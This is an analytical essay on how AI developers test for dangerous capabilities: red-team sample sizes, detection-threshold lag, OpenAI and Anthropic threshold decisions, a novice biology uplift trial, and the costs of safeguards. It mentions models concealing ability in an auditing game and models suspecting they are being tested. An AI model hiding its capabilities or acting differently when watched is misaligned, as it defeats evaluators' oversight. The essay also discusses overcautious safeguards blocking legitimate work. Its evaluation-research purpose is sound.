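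The number of prompts needed depends on what harm rate counts as acceptable. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 9,200 prompts, while distinguishing it from zero takes about 4,600. Small tests are inadequate for rare harms in either case. The harm rates are also assumptions, as Kaur acknowledges, because reliable estimates for current models are scarce.

A skilled red team can learn more from fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous drop by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, failure would reduce the odds by only a third. The attack success rate that many papers report doesn't distinguish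 these two campaigns.

Measuring the first rate requires a positive control, a model known to have the capability, such as a password-locked model. Measuring the second requires acceptable models. Kaur notes that developers often build positive controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. In the first phase of the auditing game, the blue team cleared only one model, which was one of the two concealing ability, so the team's only "safe" verdict was wrong.

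An adaptive campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. A second trial requires another team to start again without seeing the first team's notes.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, a clean result can be weaker evidence than these calculations suggest, because the positive control may not behave the same way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

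A clean result on one kind of prompt also doesn't limit the rate on another. A model might refuse every request in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and comply with the same requests in a different language. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another such set, resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those were ordinary queries, so the comparison doesn't show how well the two sets represent deliberate attacks.

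### Why tests detect a threshold late

Developers often want to know when their models cross some level of danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this as a measurement problem. They place dangers on a single scale, from mild to severe, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. If the true level is $y_t$, the chance that the estimate is no higher than $y$ is

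$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Here $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at level $u$. The integral adds up the sensitivity between $y$ and the true level, and $F$ is the chance that every test in that range misses.

Suppose the sensitivity is 1 everywhere on a scale and the developer wants to detect when a model passes level 5. At level 5.1, the tests have a $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or about 10%, chance of detecting this. The chance rises to 63% at level 6 and reaches 90% only at level 7.3. On average, the estimate is about one level too low.

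A developer can compensate by setting the alarm lower. In this example, an alarm at level 2.7 would have a 90% chance of going off by the time a model reached level 5. Better tests also help. With a sensitivity of 5, the original alarm would have a 90% chance of going off by about level 5.5. But if there are no tests between levels 4 and 6, a model at level 6 can't score above 4, no matter how good the easier tests are.

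Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should divide their effort between testing for dangers close to the current estimate and testing for much more severe ones. The closer tests track steady progress, while the more severe ones limit how late the alarm can be if progress is sudden. They also warn that competition between developers can stop good tests from being built or keep developers from acting on the results.

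The model assumes that an AI system always fails tests of dangers above its true level, so there are no false alarms and the estimate is always a lower bound. This assumption doesn't hold for real tests. The estimate is the maximum of all the results, so a memorised answer to one severe test would raise it to that test's level. A developer who uses the highest result as an alarm should therefore confirm that result in particular.

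### How OpenAI and Anthropic have decided

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dangerous capabilities rated High or Critical trigger extra safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* rated that system High in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Someone at OpenAI defended the decision, saying that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking the same way.

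OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* put GPT-5.2-Codex below High in computer intrusion. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treats the next model as High because OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the threshold, though again there was no definitive evidence that it had.

The "cannot rule out" standard reverses the usual null hypothesis by presuming that a model is dangerous until evidence shows otherwise. This is the right standard when missing a real danger would do great harm, but it requires a rule for what counts as ruling a danger out, and outsiders can't see what rule OpenAI uses. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, a post from ailabwatch, the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests, yet OpenAI had placed o3 below High. The scores alone don't explain the different decision, though it may have been sensible because an agent with tools can do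 more than its scores indicate.

Astra went through both stages in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that preliminary tests and expert assessments could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's agentic work for risky actions. By 1 September, after the new benchmark and the attacks on the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

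A model can meet the Critical definition by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's published evidence names one browser and one operating system, so the conclusion involves some extrapolation. But attacks this serious already worked, and waiting for more examples would have been hard to justify. The decision also didn't prevent Astra's release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September with stronger protections, and OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced intrusion skills.

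Anthropic has used similar reasoning. In 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the capability level that calls for ASL-3 safeguards, and released the model with those safeguards, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

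The same verdict on Claude Mythos 5, a month earlier, was much closer. Anthropic called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without its safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the cost rule, when a danger is this severe, an uncertain "no" may call for the same precautions as a "yes", unless those precautions are very expensive.

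The wording of the threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The new version requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that gave such a team a lot of help without replacing a leading specialist might have met the old threshold but not the new one. Readers comparing verdicts from before and after the change should check which version applied.

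Anthropic now relies less on such thresholds. *Section 2*, an outside summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a move from binary rulings towards overall judgements of risk. Overall judgements can use more of the evidence, but it is harder to say in advance what result would change them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, includes a critic's complaint that the new policy abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance of safety. Presuming that a model is dangerous has little effect if the developer can proceed with it even when it fails to clear the test.

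### When high scores meet a laboratory

A model that does well on biology tests may still be little help to a novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, they worked alone on tasks that modelled part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Such models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests.

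Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with the models reducing the success rate to about a quarter, making no difference, or multiplying it by about 2.6.

Under the usual null hypothesis of no effect, the trial found no significant uplift. If the null hypothesis is instead that the models at least double the success rate, the trial can't reject it, and so can't rule out danger, because 2 is inside the interval. It does rule out a tripling. At these success rates and the usual 5% significance level, the trial would have needed about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling if the models had no real effect.

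They had expected far more successes, 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A result of four successes in one group and five in the other would be a little under half as likely if the models doubled those odds as if they had no effect. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should therefore still give a doubling a probability of about one in three, far above a 2% threshold.

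Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. More people completed the cell-culture task with the models (68.8% against 55.3%), and the group with the models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial because successes were so rare, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

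The transcripts help explain why models that scored well on tests did not give novices a large advantage. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text can.

The trial could overstate or understate the risk. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. On the other hand, the participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and a practised user might get more help from them. The trial also did not test expert teams or the stronger models released since. The researchers say the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

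### Precaution and its costs

The best argument for acting early is that some mistakes can't be undone. A developer can remove a restriction in a day, but it can't withdraw model weights that people have downloaded or knowledge that an attacker has already used. The risk that such restrictions address has also come up in practice. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development.

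Developers can even act before any positive result. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A developer that expects rivals to pass it during a delay may count the lost lead among the harms of a false alarm.

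Safeguards can also hinder users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to computer intrusion. Overcautious safeguards can also leave dangers in place. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that organisations in one Anthropic programme used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. If Anthropic had withheld the models from everyone, attackers might have found some of those flaws first.

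Developers can reduce these harms by setting different thresholds for different users. A request for attack code is less likely to be malicious when it comes from a verified security team, and refusing it does more harm, so both factors favour a looser rule. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 at several levels of access, with 50 attempts at simulated cyber operations at each. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 at the first prompt. With access for defensive work, 46 were blocked at some point and four succeeded. With access for authorised attack testing, none were blocked and 34 succeeded. As with gpt-oss's refusals, a score of zero for the ordinary version would not have measured the model's ability.

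Developers can also make the safeguards more precise. In early testing, Claude Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1, with blocks falling by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, and users made similar requests of both models, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection.
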